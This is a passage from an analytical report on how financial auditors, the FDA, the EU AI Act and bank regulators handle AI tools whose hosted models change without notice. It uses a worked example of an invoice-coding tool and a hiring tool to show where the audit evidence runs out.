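The redirect on 8 October is enough to rule out benchmarking. Without it, benchmarking a hosted model would still have been difficult. Even if the vendor had pinned a Claude model, the auditor could not have verified that the weights, filters and servers had stayed the same. Facchini's repeated test showed that results can change under the same returned model name.

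The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers see or alter the source code. The standard dates from 2007, when a company typically installed a program and kept it until the next release, so a program the customer couldn't alter would probably stay the same. The manufacturer can't alter its hosted model either, but the provider can, so the auditor can no longer infer much from this restriction. The version of AS 2201 that takes effect on 15 December 2026 amends one paragraph on planning and adds one at the end of the main text, but leaves the benchmarking paragraphs unchanged.

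A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could come much closer to meeting the conditions, because it could give the auditor a fingerprint of the weights file and a log of every change to the software that runs the model. The auditor could then test the vendor's change controls in the usual way.

### Can a variable model have a benchmark at all?

The PCAOB allows benchmarking because fully automated controls don't generally break down through human failure. A language model fits this premise well in the narrow sense that it doesn't skip checks because of fatigue.

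If a rule with a €10,000 limit lets an invoice for €9,999 through and stops one for €10,001, an auditor can read the rule and conclude that it will treat every other amount correctly too. Auditors therefore often test an automated control on only one transaction of each kind. With a language model, 500 correct answers don't prove that the next one will be correct; they only support an estimate of how often the model will be wrong on similar invoices. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this, because the model can still repeat the same wrong answer.

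The auditor could instead test the tool by sampling its work, as auditors do with a clerk. If 60 randomly chosen items contain no errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. The tool's error rate in March was 4%, which is below that limit. But a tool with this error rate would process 60 invoices without a mistake only about 9% of the time (0.96⁶⁰), so it would usually fail a test that a careful clerk would pass. A larger sample that allows for some errors could show that the rate is below 5%, but the company would still need a way to catch the errors.

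It therefore makes more sense to treat the model as a process that makes mistakes at an estimated rate, and to treat whatever catches those mistakes as the control. This fits COSO's advice to treat a model's outputs as claims that need validation. An auditor can still benchmark the fixed software around the model, such as the rule that rejects any account not on the company's list.

Some controls combine the two. In one of COSO's examples, an AI system posts a match only if its confidence is above a validated threshold, and several people must approve any change to that threshold. The threshold is an ordinary setting, and the auditor can verify that it is still 90%. But the confidence score comes from the model. After a redirect, matches scored at 90% may be wrong more often than they were in March, even though nobody has changed the setting. COSO's example therefore includes regular monitoring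 for changes in the model's behaviour.

If the model is frozen, an auditor could perhaps carry forward an error rate as a baseline, but it would hold only while the invoices remained similar. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that is designed for a file containing only positive amounts and stops working when credits begin to appear. The invoice tool could have the same problem if a supplier started sending credit notes.

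### What SOC reports and ISO certificates cover

When a supplier's service is part of the system that produces a company's accounts, the PCAOB requires the auditor to consider the supplier's activities too. The auditor can get evidence by obtaining a report from the supplier's independent auditor, testing the company's checks on the supplier's work, or testing controls at the supplier.

The first is usually the most convenient. In the United States, these reports are called SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that matter to customers' financial reporting. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, publishes the guide for accountants who write such reports and auditors who use them, *Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization*.

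A type 1 report describes the supplier's controls and assesses their design on one date. A type 2 report also contains tests of whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The PCAOB does not accept a type 1 report as evidence that the controls worked.

| Document | What the independent party examines | Does it cover the model's behaviour after an update? |
|---|---|---|
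| SOC 1, type 2 | Controls relevant to customers' accounts, over a period | Only if it includes a control for retesting updates |
| SOC 2, type 2 | Controls over security, and sometimes availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Possibly, if it includes processing integrity and a suitable control |
| SOC 3 | The same subjects as SOC 2, in a short public report | It doesn't give enough detail to tell |
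| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments | No, although the organisation's procedures may include retesting |
| Agreed-upon procedures report | Specified tests, with the results | Yes, if the parties choose those tests |

A vendor's SOC 1 report could include a control that requires an employee to rerun 1,000 test invoices before every model change and a manager to approve the change before it goes live. The service auditor would then examine a sample of the changes for evidence that both steps happened. That would be useful, but the auditor's opinion would cover the procedure, not the accuracy of the newest model. And if the vendor learned of the redirect only afterwards, the service auditor would have no rerun to examine.

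The report may also exclude the model provider. Under the carve-out method, a report describes the services a supplier buys from other companies but leaves those companies' controls out of the examination. If the invoice vendor's report leaves out the model provider's controls, it could be entirely favourable and contain no evidence about the model. The manufacturer's auditor should check which companies the report covers before looking at the results.

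Most SOC reports also assume that customers do some checks themselves. If the vendor's report assumes that customers review the tool's proposals, the auditor has to find out whether the manufacturer does so. In January, the manufacturer stopped reviewing proposals for invoices up to €10,000.

SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are useful for choosing a vendor, but they are weak evidence for a financial audit. A company can have excellent security and clear responsibilities for AI while its model wrongly records repair costs as building assets. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, seven months before server faults made some of Claude's answers worse. The certification covered how Anthropic manages AI, not the quality of each answer, so the faults don't mean the certification body made a mistake.

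The AICPA has proposed updates to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to Journal of Accountancy. KPMG expects the new criteria to cover AI and other emerging technologies. Accountants may eventually offer a separate report on AI systems. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* suggests that it would resemble a SOC report in some ways, though nobody has settled on a name. One software company calls its version an "evaluation report", because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places.

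### From the end of the report to the end of the year

Suppose the vendor's SOC 1 report covers the twelve months to 30 September, and the redirect to the new model comes eight days later. Even if the service auditor tested every relevant control thoroughly, the report contains nothing about the model that codes the company's invoices in the last twelve weeks of the year.

The PCAOB requires additional procedures when a significant period has passed between the tests in the report and the date of the opinion. The auditor first asks management whether it knows of changes in the supplier's controls. Such changes might show up in notices from the supplier, new contacts there, different reports or data, revised contracts, or errors in the supplier's work. The auditor also considers whether other audit work points to a change.

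Suppliers often cover these months with a "bridge letter", in which their management states that the controls have not changed materially since the report. The invoice vendor could honestly sign one in January, because the provider changed the model while the vendor's own controls stayed the same. The manufacturer's auditor should therefore ask specifically which model names the vendor requested and received between 1 October and 31 December, and when each changed. The vendor can answer only if it kept a record of the names, and after an unmarked redirect like Google's it would also need the provider's changelog.

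How much more evidence the auditor needs depends on the length of the gap, the importance of the service, any known errors, and the nature of the changes. A three-month gap might be harmless for a payroll system that hasn't changed. The invoice tool received a new model during the gap, so the auditor would want more than a letter. The PCAOB suggests evaluating the company's own procedures, contacting the supplier through the company, asking for a service auditor to do additional work, or visiting the supplier.

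A similar problem can arise after year end. If the provider changes the model again on 20 January and the auditor signs in February, the opinion still concerns the controls as they were on 31 December. But the auditor has to ask about changes between year end and signing. If the January change materially affects the controls, the auditor's report must describe it or point readers to management's description.

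The auditor can't pass on the responsibility by citing the vendor's report, because the PCAOB tells auditors not to refer to a service auditor's report in their opinion on controls.

### Testing the company's own checks

The second kind of evidence comes from the buyer. The PCAOB gives two examples of checks that an auditor can test: the buyer independently repeats some of the supplier's work, or it compares the supplier's output with the source documents. Both checks work without access to the model, even after it changes.

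Each month, the manufacturer could have a clerk code 300 invoices chosen at random from those the tool posts unchecked. The clerk should not see the tool's answers first, because it is easy to agree with a plausible proposal. More than 18 mistakes by the tool would count as an exception. With an error rate of 4%, this would happen by chance in about 3% of months. If the rate doubled to 8%, there would be an exception in about 88% of months.

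In this second run through the year, the monthly sample contains between 8 and 16 errors from January to September. The October sample, which comes back early in November, contains 22, and most of the additional errors are repairs booked as building costs. The head of accounts payable sends all new invoices for repairs and building work to a clerk. The department then checks the repair and building invoices that the tool has posted since 8 October and corrects the errors. At that point, the error in the company's profit is around €600,000 for October, well below the €2 million that would be material, and the corrections remove most of it before the year ends.

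The auditor chooses a few months, recodes some of the 300 invoices, and checks that the clerk did the work on time. For the October sample, the auditor also checks who investigated the exception and whether the corrections were complete. On this evidence, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the monthly check was effective on 31 December. The tool got worse in October, but the company noticed and corrected the accounts.

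The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control itself, and doesn't let them infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts. Examining the year's invoices and finding few mistakes would therefore not be enough. The low error rate could be due to luck, or to a model that the provider will replace next month.

The check adds labor costs. If a clerk takes three minutes to code an invoice, coding the sample of 300 takes 15 hours a month, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. The manufacturer could reduce the sample in quiet months and increase it after any announced change, as long as it set the rule beforehand.

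### Who can rerun the tests

The manufacturer's internal audit department could also rerun the March invoices in October, using the paired comparison described earlier for testing an update. The outside auditor may use this work to an extent that depends on the competence and objectivity of the people who did it and on the risk associated with the control. The PCAOB expects internal auditors to be both competent and objective, and it doesn't allow the outside auditor to use work by people with low objectivity, however competent they are.

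A vendor that signs its own regression attestation may be very competent, but it wants to keep the customer, which seriously limits how far an auditor can rely on the attestation. The auditor could use it to learn which version changed and where to look for errors, but should not treat it as an independent test.

The vendor and its customers could get much better evidence from an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which an independent accountant performs the tests they specify and reports the results without giving an overall opinion. They could have the accountant rerun 1,000 invoices after every model change and list the errors by type. The PCAOB accepts such a report as possible evidence if it describes relevant tests of controls, but the auditor has to judge whether the tests are sufficient.

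The third kind of evidence, testing at the supplier, is realistic for a vendor with a few large customers. The auditor could ask to see how the vendor learned of the redirect, when it reran its tests and who approved the result. A vendor with 200 customers will not want to host an auditor for each of them, and a model provider with millions of users is even less likely to allow it.

If the manufacturer had no monthly check, no useful report and no access to the vendor, the auditor would have to decide whether the missing evidence was a restriction on the audit or a weakness in the company's controls. When a restriction prevents necessary audit work, the auditor has to withdraw or decline to give an opinion. But here management would also have no evidence that anything would catch a material error, so the auditor might well report a material weakness.

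### What US regulators and accountants have said

American regulators have so far kept to existing principles. Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* covers a June 2026 conference at which Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said AI was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance. He suggested that the staff might instead publish reminders and questions. He asked, for example, what assurance a company gets from its service providers about the AI in their services. He also doubted whether management always knows which of those services use AI.

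The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement on 3 December 2026 whose title, as given in Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), ends with "The Guiding Principles Still Hold". According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl said that management remains responsible for the accounts and the controls and cannot shift this responsibility to a technology vendor. He wants people to review more of a system's output while its reliability is unproven. A company may later check fewer outputs as they appear, but it can't give up human oversight.

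Hohl's advice seems to favour a check like the manufacturer's monthly sample. The advice also suggests that the company should check more invoices after 8 October, because the new model is unproven even if there was some reason to trust the old one. But an auditor cannot work out from a general duty to supervise how large the sample should be or how many errors to accept.

The accountants' guidance is more practical but unfinished. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, describes a practice aid from October 2026 that advises auditors to find out early in the audit how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. The aid distinguishes AI from standard automation because the difference can affect the auditor's assessment of risk. The AICPA plans to add more on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, the part the manufacturer's auditor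 needs most. It has published separate guidance on how a supplier's use of AI may affect SOC 1 and SOC 2 examinations.

The PCAOB has not written a rule for this case. Its staff's *Generative AI Spotlight* mentions a research project on whether auditors need new guidance or changes to the standards. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit* notes that the PCAOB's recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis explicitly do not cover AI. Auditors therefore have to apply the 2007 paragraphs to hosted models themselves, and firms could reasonably disagree about how much evidence a redirect requires.

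### Audit findings with an expiry condition

A service auditor's report doesn't expire when the supplier's system changes. It covers a fixed twelve months, and the reader has to find out what has happened since. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings about companies that develop the most capable AI models state the assumptions they depend on, and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

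Under their proposal, auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at long intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

For the invoice tool, this would work like the expiry line in a regression attestation, except that an independent accountant would issue the finding. If the finding lapsed on 8 October, the manufacturer's auditor would know how many weeks of the year it covered.

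It is hard to choose which conditions should end the finding. If it lapsed with every change to the provider's servers, it might never last a month. If it lapsed only when the model name changed, it would have stayed in force during the Claude faults of August 2025. An unexplained alarm from an endpoint monitor could suspend the finding until someone had rerun the invoices. Somebody other than the vendor should have the power to suspend it, because the vendor would have to tell its customers and might hesitate.

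Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have secure access to non-public information, including the models' internals and the company's records. They define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the fourth, they could rule out materially significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline, with the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

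Such access could help a financial auditor. Customers cannot check whether a provider keeps a pinned model's weights fixed or announces every change it promised to announce, but an independent party inside the company could. If that party tested the provider's change controls and published the result every year, a customer's auditor would have some of the evidence that benchmarking requires and that is now missing for hosted models.

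The first steps in this direction came in late 2026, though for a different purpose. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

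The manufacturer's auditor can read the evaluators' reports as background on how carefully a provider manages its models. But the evaluators are not service auditors, and evaluating a model's safety does not test controls over customers' invoices. A delay could also push a report past the auditor's February signing deadline. The evaluators' agreements would be useful in a financial audit only if they included the provider's change log, with a dated statement of which served models changed during the year.

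## Which updates need a new assessment: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

The manufacturer's auditor can judge a model change only after it has happened. Regulators of riskier products try to define in advance which changes a seller may make on its own and which need a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this in the most detail, for AI software that doctors use in diagnosis and treatment.

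A medical device maker must generally file a new marketing submission before making any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for a maker that wants to retrain its software every few months. According to *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI after sale, FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and their makers generally keep them locked.

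### Permission for changes that haven't happened yet

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker get permission for specified future changes together with permission to sell the device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, and Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

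1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, how often updates will come, and whether people or software will carry them out.
2. The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the new version will reach users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

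Departing from an authorised plan can be illegal, even though the guidance isn't binding. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission before release. If the company releases the change without one, US law generally treats the device as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seek an injunction or seize the product.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. Because the comparison is always with the original device, small losses in sensitivity can't add up unnoticed over several updates.

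An improvement can also need a new submission. In the same example, a retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the old model couldn't do. The company can't add this to the device's approved uses under the plan, because the plan contains no tests for predictions.

FDA also wants companies to use the device's label to tell users about updates. The label should state that the device has a change plan and that updates may alter its performance. After an update, it should describe what changed, how the company tested the change and how well the device performs. FDA suggests that the protocol also cover whether users can read the new label before installing an update and whether they can refuse the update. A hospital would then have much of the information that a regression attestation gives a buyer.

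### Five updates to one device

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it together with a change plan, which its developer has since used to update the diagnostic model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The developer also had to compare the two versions in subgroups of patients and confirm that the new one was not unacceptably worse in any of them.

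Only the first row below describes Fibresolve's real update. The others apply FDA's rules and invented examples to the same device.

| Update | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that meets every target | No | The plan covers the change, and the company followed the protocol |
| The same retraining, but sensitivity misses its target | The update can't ship under the plan | It failed a test that FDA had approved |
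| Retraining tested against a different reference diagnosis | Yes | The plan covers the change but not this way of testing it |
| Diagnosis of another lung disease | Almost certainly | The device would have a new use |
| A version that gives results directly to patients | Yes | Patients can't check the result as a doctor can |

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that if an update fails its tests, FDA recommends that the company record the failure and not implement the change. This safeguard keeps patients on the old version, which still works and which FDA has reviewed.

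### How many devices have a plan

Most new AI devices still come without a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, and 17 came from US companies.

These counts don't measure the quality of the plans, which outsiders will often find hard to judge. FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, but companies can leave out trade secrets. Many summaries also omit details about the patients in the tests. Only 77 of the 168 gave their sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 gave race or ethnicity. Without this information, a hospital can't tell whether the original test covered patients like its own, so a later promise to match the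 original results is less useful to it.

In November 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had authorised these plans but no device that adapts by itself, Healthcare Dive reported. The approved plans covered updates that a company would prepare, test and then release.

### A device built on someone else's model

A device with a language model can get a plan. FDA cleared UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their medication, with one in December 2025. According to McGuireWoods, the company describes UpDoc as the first authorised device of its kind in which patients deal directly with large language models. The software carries out a treatment plan that a clinician has specified. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes the design as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

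That design limits the damage a new model can do. An update might change how UpDoc asks a patient about her blood sugar, but it shouldn't change the rule that turns her answer into a dose. The new model could still misunderstand the answer and pass a wrong number to the rule, so the company would need to test the conversation as well.

In principle, a company could write a plan for a device that runs on a hosted model. The plan could name the current version, describe the move to a named successor as a planned change, and specify the clinical tests the successor must pass. FDA wants planned changes to be specific, so permission to use whatever model the provider serves next would be much harder to get.

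The plan's main safeguard would also be weaker. If the provider gives 60 days' notice and the successor fails the tests, the company can keep the old model until the 60 days end, but then has to find another model or switch the function off. If the provider redirects requests to the new model without warning, the company can't follow its protocol, and the new model reaches patients before anyone has tested it.

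FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asked how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering several ways to handle changes to a device, from a note in the device maker's own quality records to FDA's permission before the change, with a change plan as one option in between. Covington adds that FDA asked about using contracts and technical controls to detect model updates, and that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it.

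The company may know little about that model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the model can affect which requests the device refuses, how it formats answers and how versions are controlled, while the provider keeps the model's internals secret. FDA suggests a "master file", in which a model provider would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to in their own submissions. Innolitics reports that the information could include "update notification commitments". This would be an improvement on a documentation page that the provider can edit at any time. But the file would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges in its question about it that providers have "limited incentive to disclose".

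FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this trade-off. In 2024 it had proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch a cloud provider changing a model unexpectedly. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but the proposal is sensible because a nightly test could reveal a large change within about a day. The test would probably miss a fault that affects very few requests, like Anthropic's routing error in early August 2025.

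Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. In her experience, FDA has been reluctant to accept monitoring after sale in place of evidence gathered before sale, although its guidance already allows this in some cases. She also notes that the current quality rules require new checks after a design change, but generative AI can drift without one. The discussion paper sets no rules, and the comment period closed only on 19 October. Covington thinks a formal policy could be months or years away.

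### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use. A tool that filters job applications is high-risk, but the manufacturer's invoice tool normally isn't. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI agents for finance and accounting as high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness. The manufacturer therefore gets none of the protection described below unless it writes similar duties into its contract.

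Under the Act, the vendor of a hiring tool is the provider of a high-risk system, a company such as OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the employer using the tool is the deployer.

Before selling a hiring tool, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the tool meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. For hiring tools, the vendor does this itself, without an outside body.

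Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the tool's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the vendor assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. The vendor can avoid a new assessment by planning the change in the original one, or by showing that an unplanned change affects neither compliance nor purpose.

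Article 43(4) also expressly exempts changes that the vendor determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. This exemption resembles FDA's plan, but it covers only systems that "continue to learn" after sale. A hosted model usually changes because another company replaces it, not because it learns from the vendor's job applications. A vendor that plans to switch models would therefore do better to rely on Article 3(23), which defines "substantial modification" to exclude changes the vendor has foreseen or planned.

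The Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists this as an open question and describes FDA's plan as the most developed model to follow. A sentence such as "we may change the model from time to time" would hardly be enough, because the vendor could not have assessed a change described so vaguely. A plan that names the tests and the pass marks would be much easier to defend.

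Under the accuracy requirements, the vendor must declare the accuracy that users can expect, and the tool must perform consistently throughout its life. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* concludes that, for a system its maker retrains, the declared figure should describe the training recipe, because you can't infer from one trained version how the next will perform. The vendor of a tool with a hosted model doesn't control the recipe and can measure accuracy only for the models it has tested, so the declared figure may no longer hold whenever the model changes.

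### A new model beneath a hiring tool

Suppose that in 2028, when the EU AI Act's duties for hiring tools will apply, a vendor sells a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The figures here are invented. On 2,000 test applications, the tool agreed with experienced recruiters 88% of the time, and the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.91. The vendor may switch to a newer model under its technical documentation if agreement is at least 86% and the ratio is at least 0.85.

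In March, the model provider announces that it will shut down the old model in 60 days. Article 53 requires the provider to give the vendor up-to-date documentation about the new model, so that the vendor understands what it can and can't do and can meet its own duties. This documentation helps with the technical work, but it is general, so the vendor can't learn from it how the model will rank these applicants.

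The vendor may get more from Article 25(4), which requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the vendor needs to comply. The paragraph's exemption for free and open-source components expressly excludes general-purpose models, so the paragraph appears to cover model providers. For example, the agreement could provide access to both models for 60 days.

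The vendor tests the new model. Agreement rises to 90%, but the ratio for women falls to 0.81. The change no longer fits the vendor's plan, even though the tool has become more accurate. The switch probably affects compliance too, because the vendor has to control the risk of discrimination. The vendor can change its prompt, try another model or carry out a new assessment.

The vendor changes the prompt and repeats the test with applications it hasn't used before. Agreement is now 89% and the ratio 0.88, so the switch meets the plan and needs no new assessment. The vendor still has to update its technical documentation and correct any figures in its instructions to employers.

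A less careful vendor could have carried out a new assessment, lowered the limit to 0.80 and approved its own tool. It would have had to justify the lower limit in its documentation, and a regulator could have challenged it later, but nobody outside the company would have had to agree beforehand. FDA, by contrast, reviews the pass marks before a device with a plan goes on sale.

After the switch, Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions, monitor how the tool works and assign competent people to oversee it. The employer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool endangers applicants' fundamental rights, for example because far fewer women now get interviews, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities.

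Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse such information throughout the tool's life to check that it still complies. One employer with 40 applicants a month can't tell a real fall in the ratio from chance, but a vendor with 200 such customers can combine their results. This will work only if the vendor records which model handled each application.

Under Article 25, the employer can also become the system's provider, with all the vendor's duties. This happens if the tool lets customers choose a model and the employer's choice amounts to a substantial modification. Employers therefore have reason to be cautious about selecting "the latest model" in a settings menu. After such a modification, the original vendor has to supply information, including known limitations where relevant.

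Suppose the model provider redirects requests in March without warning, and the tool immediately starts selecting women at 0.81 times the rate for men. The definition of a substantial modification depends on the change and its effects, and doesn't require the vendor to have made the change. On this reading, the employers are using a tool that needs a new assessment, but the vendor can't begin one because it doesn't know the tool has changed.

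Article 25 applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so a literal reading could make the model provider responsible for the hiring tool. That would be a stretch when the provider changed one model for all its customers and may never have heard of the tool.

### Does the Act require notice?

Facchini claims, as part of a theory of evidence anchoring, that "no provider is bound to announce" when a change makes an audit result out of date. The Act supports this as far as a fixed notice period is concerned. Article 53 requires model providers to keep their documentation up to date, and the Act's list of minimum contents includes the model's release date. Neither these requirements nor Article 25(4) sets a number of days' notice before a change. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms for agreements under Article 25(4).

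The Act does, however, give a vendor some basis for demanding notice. A vendor can't keep a high-risk tool compliant if the model changes without its knowledge, so there is a good argument that the "necessary information" in Article 25(4) includes notice of a coming change. The length of notice would depend on the agreement. If a large model provider offers a small vendor only its standard terms, the vendor would have to consider whether it can use that model in a hiring tool at all.

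Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the vendor's side. They argue that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently satisfy the Act's requirements. If the same reasoning applies to a hiring tool, a vendor that isn't told of a model change still has to detect it in some other way or choose a model that won't change unannounced. Article 12 supports this, because it requires high-risk systems to log events that help to identify a possible substantial modification.

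Ferrario and Hatherley point out that the Act also leaves open how a system's users should learn about changes that stay within the limits of the original assessment, such as the switch to the new model with the revised prompt.

Little official guidance existed to settle these disagreements when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026. The AI Office had published nothing specific on agents whose behaviour changes in use, and most of the technical standards that would spell out the requirements were still confidential drafts. Facchini wants the law to go further by requiring providers to announce changes to their models and to identify the exact version in every response. Identifying the version would help even when a provider failed to announce a change.

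### What applies in December 2026

Most of the duties in the hiring example don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for hiring tools were due to start. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as employment, education and credit. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, puts the delay at 16 months for these uses and 12 months for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

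| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Model provider | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Assessment, declared accuracy, supplier agreements and monitoring for hiring tools (Articles 13, 15, 25, 43 and 72) | Vendor | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
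| Oversight, monitoring and logs for hiring tools (Article 26) | Employer | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices | Mainly the product's maker | From 2 August 2028 |

The amendments did not roll back anything already in force. They added two prohibited practices, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

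The model provider's duties have therefore started before those of the vendor that depends on them. In December 2026, a hiring vendor can ask for documentation of a recent model, but the Act doesn't yet require the vendor to assess its own tool after it switches models. For an older model such as gpt-4.1, released in April 2025, the documentation isn't due until August 2027, seven months after OpenAI plans to shut the model down. Other laws still apply to the hiring tool, including discrimination law and the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions.

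Article 111 also exempts hiring tools already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The Act's preamble treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A model swap in 2028 could therefore bring an old tool under the high-risk rules for the first time. Its vendor would also find it hard to argue that it had planned the swap in the original assessment, because the tool may never have been assessed.

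Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that companies could voluntarily adopt the Act's way of managing change, even for systems that aren't high-risk. The manufacturer could ask its invoice vendor for a short plan that lists the changes the vendor expects to make, the tests for each change and the scores that would stop a release.

### When the firm doesn't know

Under both regimes, a company is asked to describe future versions of its product. This is reasonable when the company retrains its own software, because it chooses the data, the method and the date. If the product uses a model hosted by a vendor, the company has to describe versions that the vendor will make, and it may learn of them only when they are already in use.

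FDA's plan is stronger for known changes, because the agency reviews the tests beforehand and a version that fails them doesn't ship. The EU AI Act reaches further, because it places duties on the model provider itself, whereas FDA's master file would be voluntary. Neither regime guarantees that a model provider will warn the companies that depend on it in time for them to run their tests.

A company can partly make up for this by planning for model changes it doesn't hear about. Its plan could require the software to stop making automatic recommendations whenever the returned model name changes or an endpoint monitor raises an unexplained alarm. FDA already asks device makers to consider restoring a previous version if an update goes wrong. With a hosted model that may be impossible, so recruiters would have to read the applications themselves until the tool had passed its tests again. The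 vendor should check in advance that its customers have enough recruiters to do so.

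## What banks and the US government require of AI vendors

Banks and US government agencies have more influence over AI vendors than the manufacturer with its invoice tool, because they buy a great deal of software and have rules about what to check before relying on someone else's model. For example, a bank can tell a vendor that the bank isn't allowed to sign a contract without an audit right. That argument works only if the rule is binding, and some of the best-known rules aren't binding.

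### How a bank checks a purchased model

Banks were buying statistical models long before they bought language models, for example to predict which borrowers would default. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on such models, known as SR 11-7. It applied the same principles to purchased models as to models a bank had built itself, and asked banks to do four things:

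1. Get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, intended use, test results and limitations.
2. Test the model against the bank's own outcomes, because a model that worked on other banks' customers may not work on this bank's.
3. Keep monitoring the model, and expect the vendor to do the same and share its findings.
4. Plan for losing the vendor, and keep enough knowledge in the bank to manage without it.

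Suppose a bank uses a purchased model to approve 10,000 loans in January, and the model predicts that 3% of them, or 300, will default within a year. If 420 default, the bank has good reason to doubt the model. If defaults were independent, the number would typically vary by only about 17 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97). But defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so the bank should check whether other models were wrong by as much.

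This test takes a year. If the vendor replaced the model in June, the bank learns the following January how well the old model worked. The manufacturer doesn't have to wait that long, because a clerk can work out the right account for an invoice the same day.

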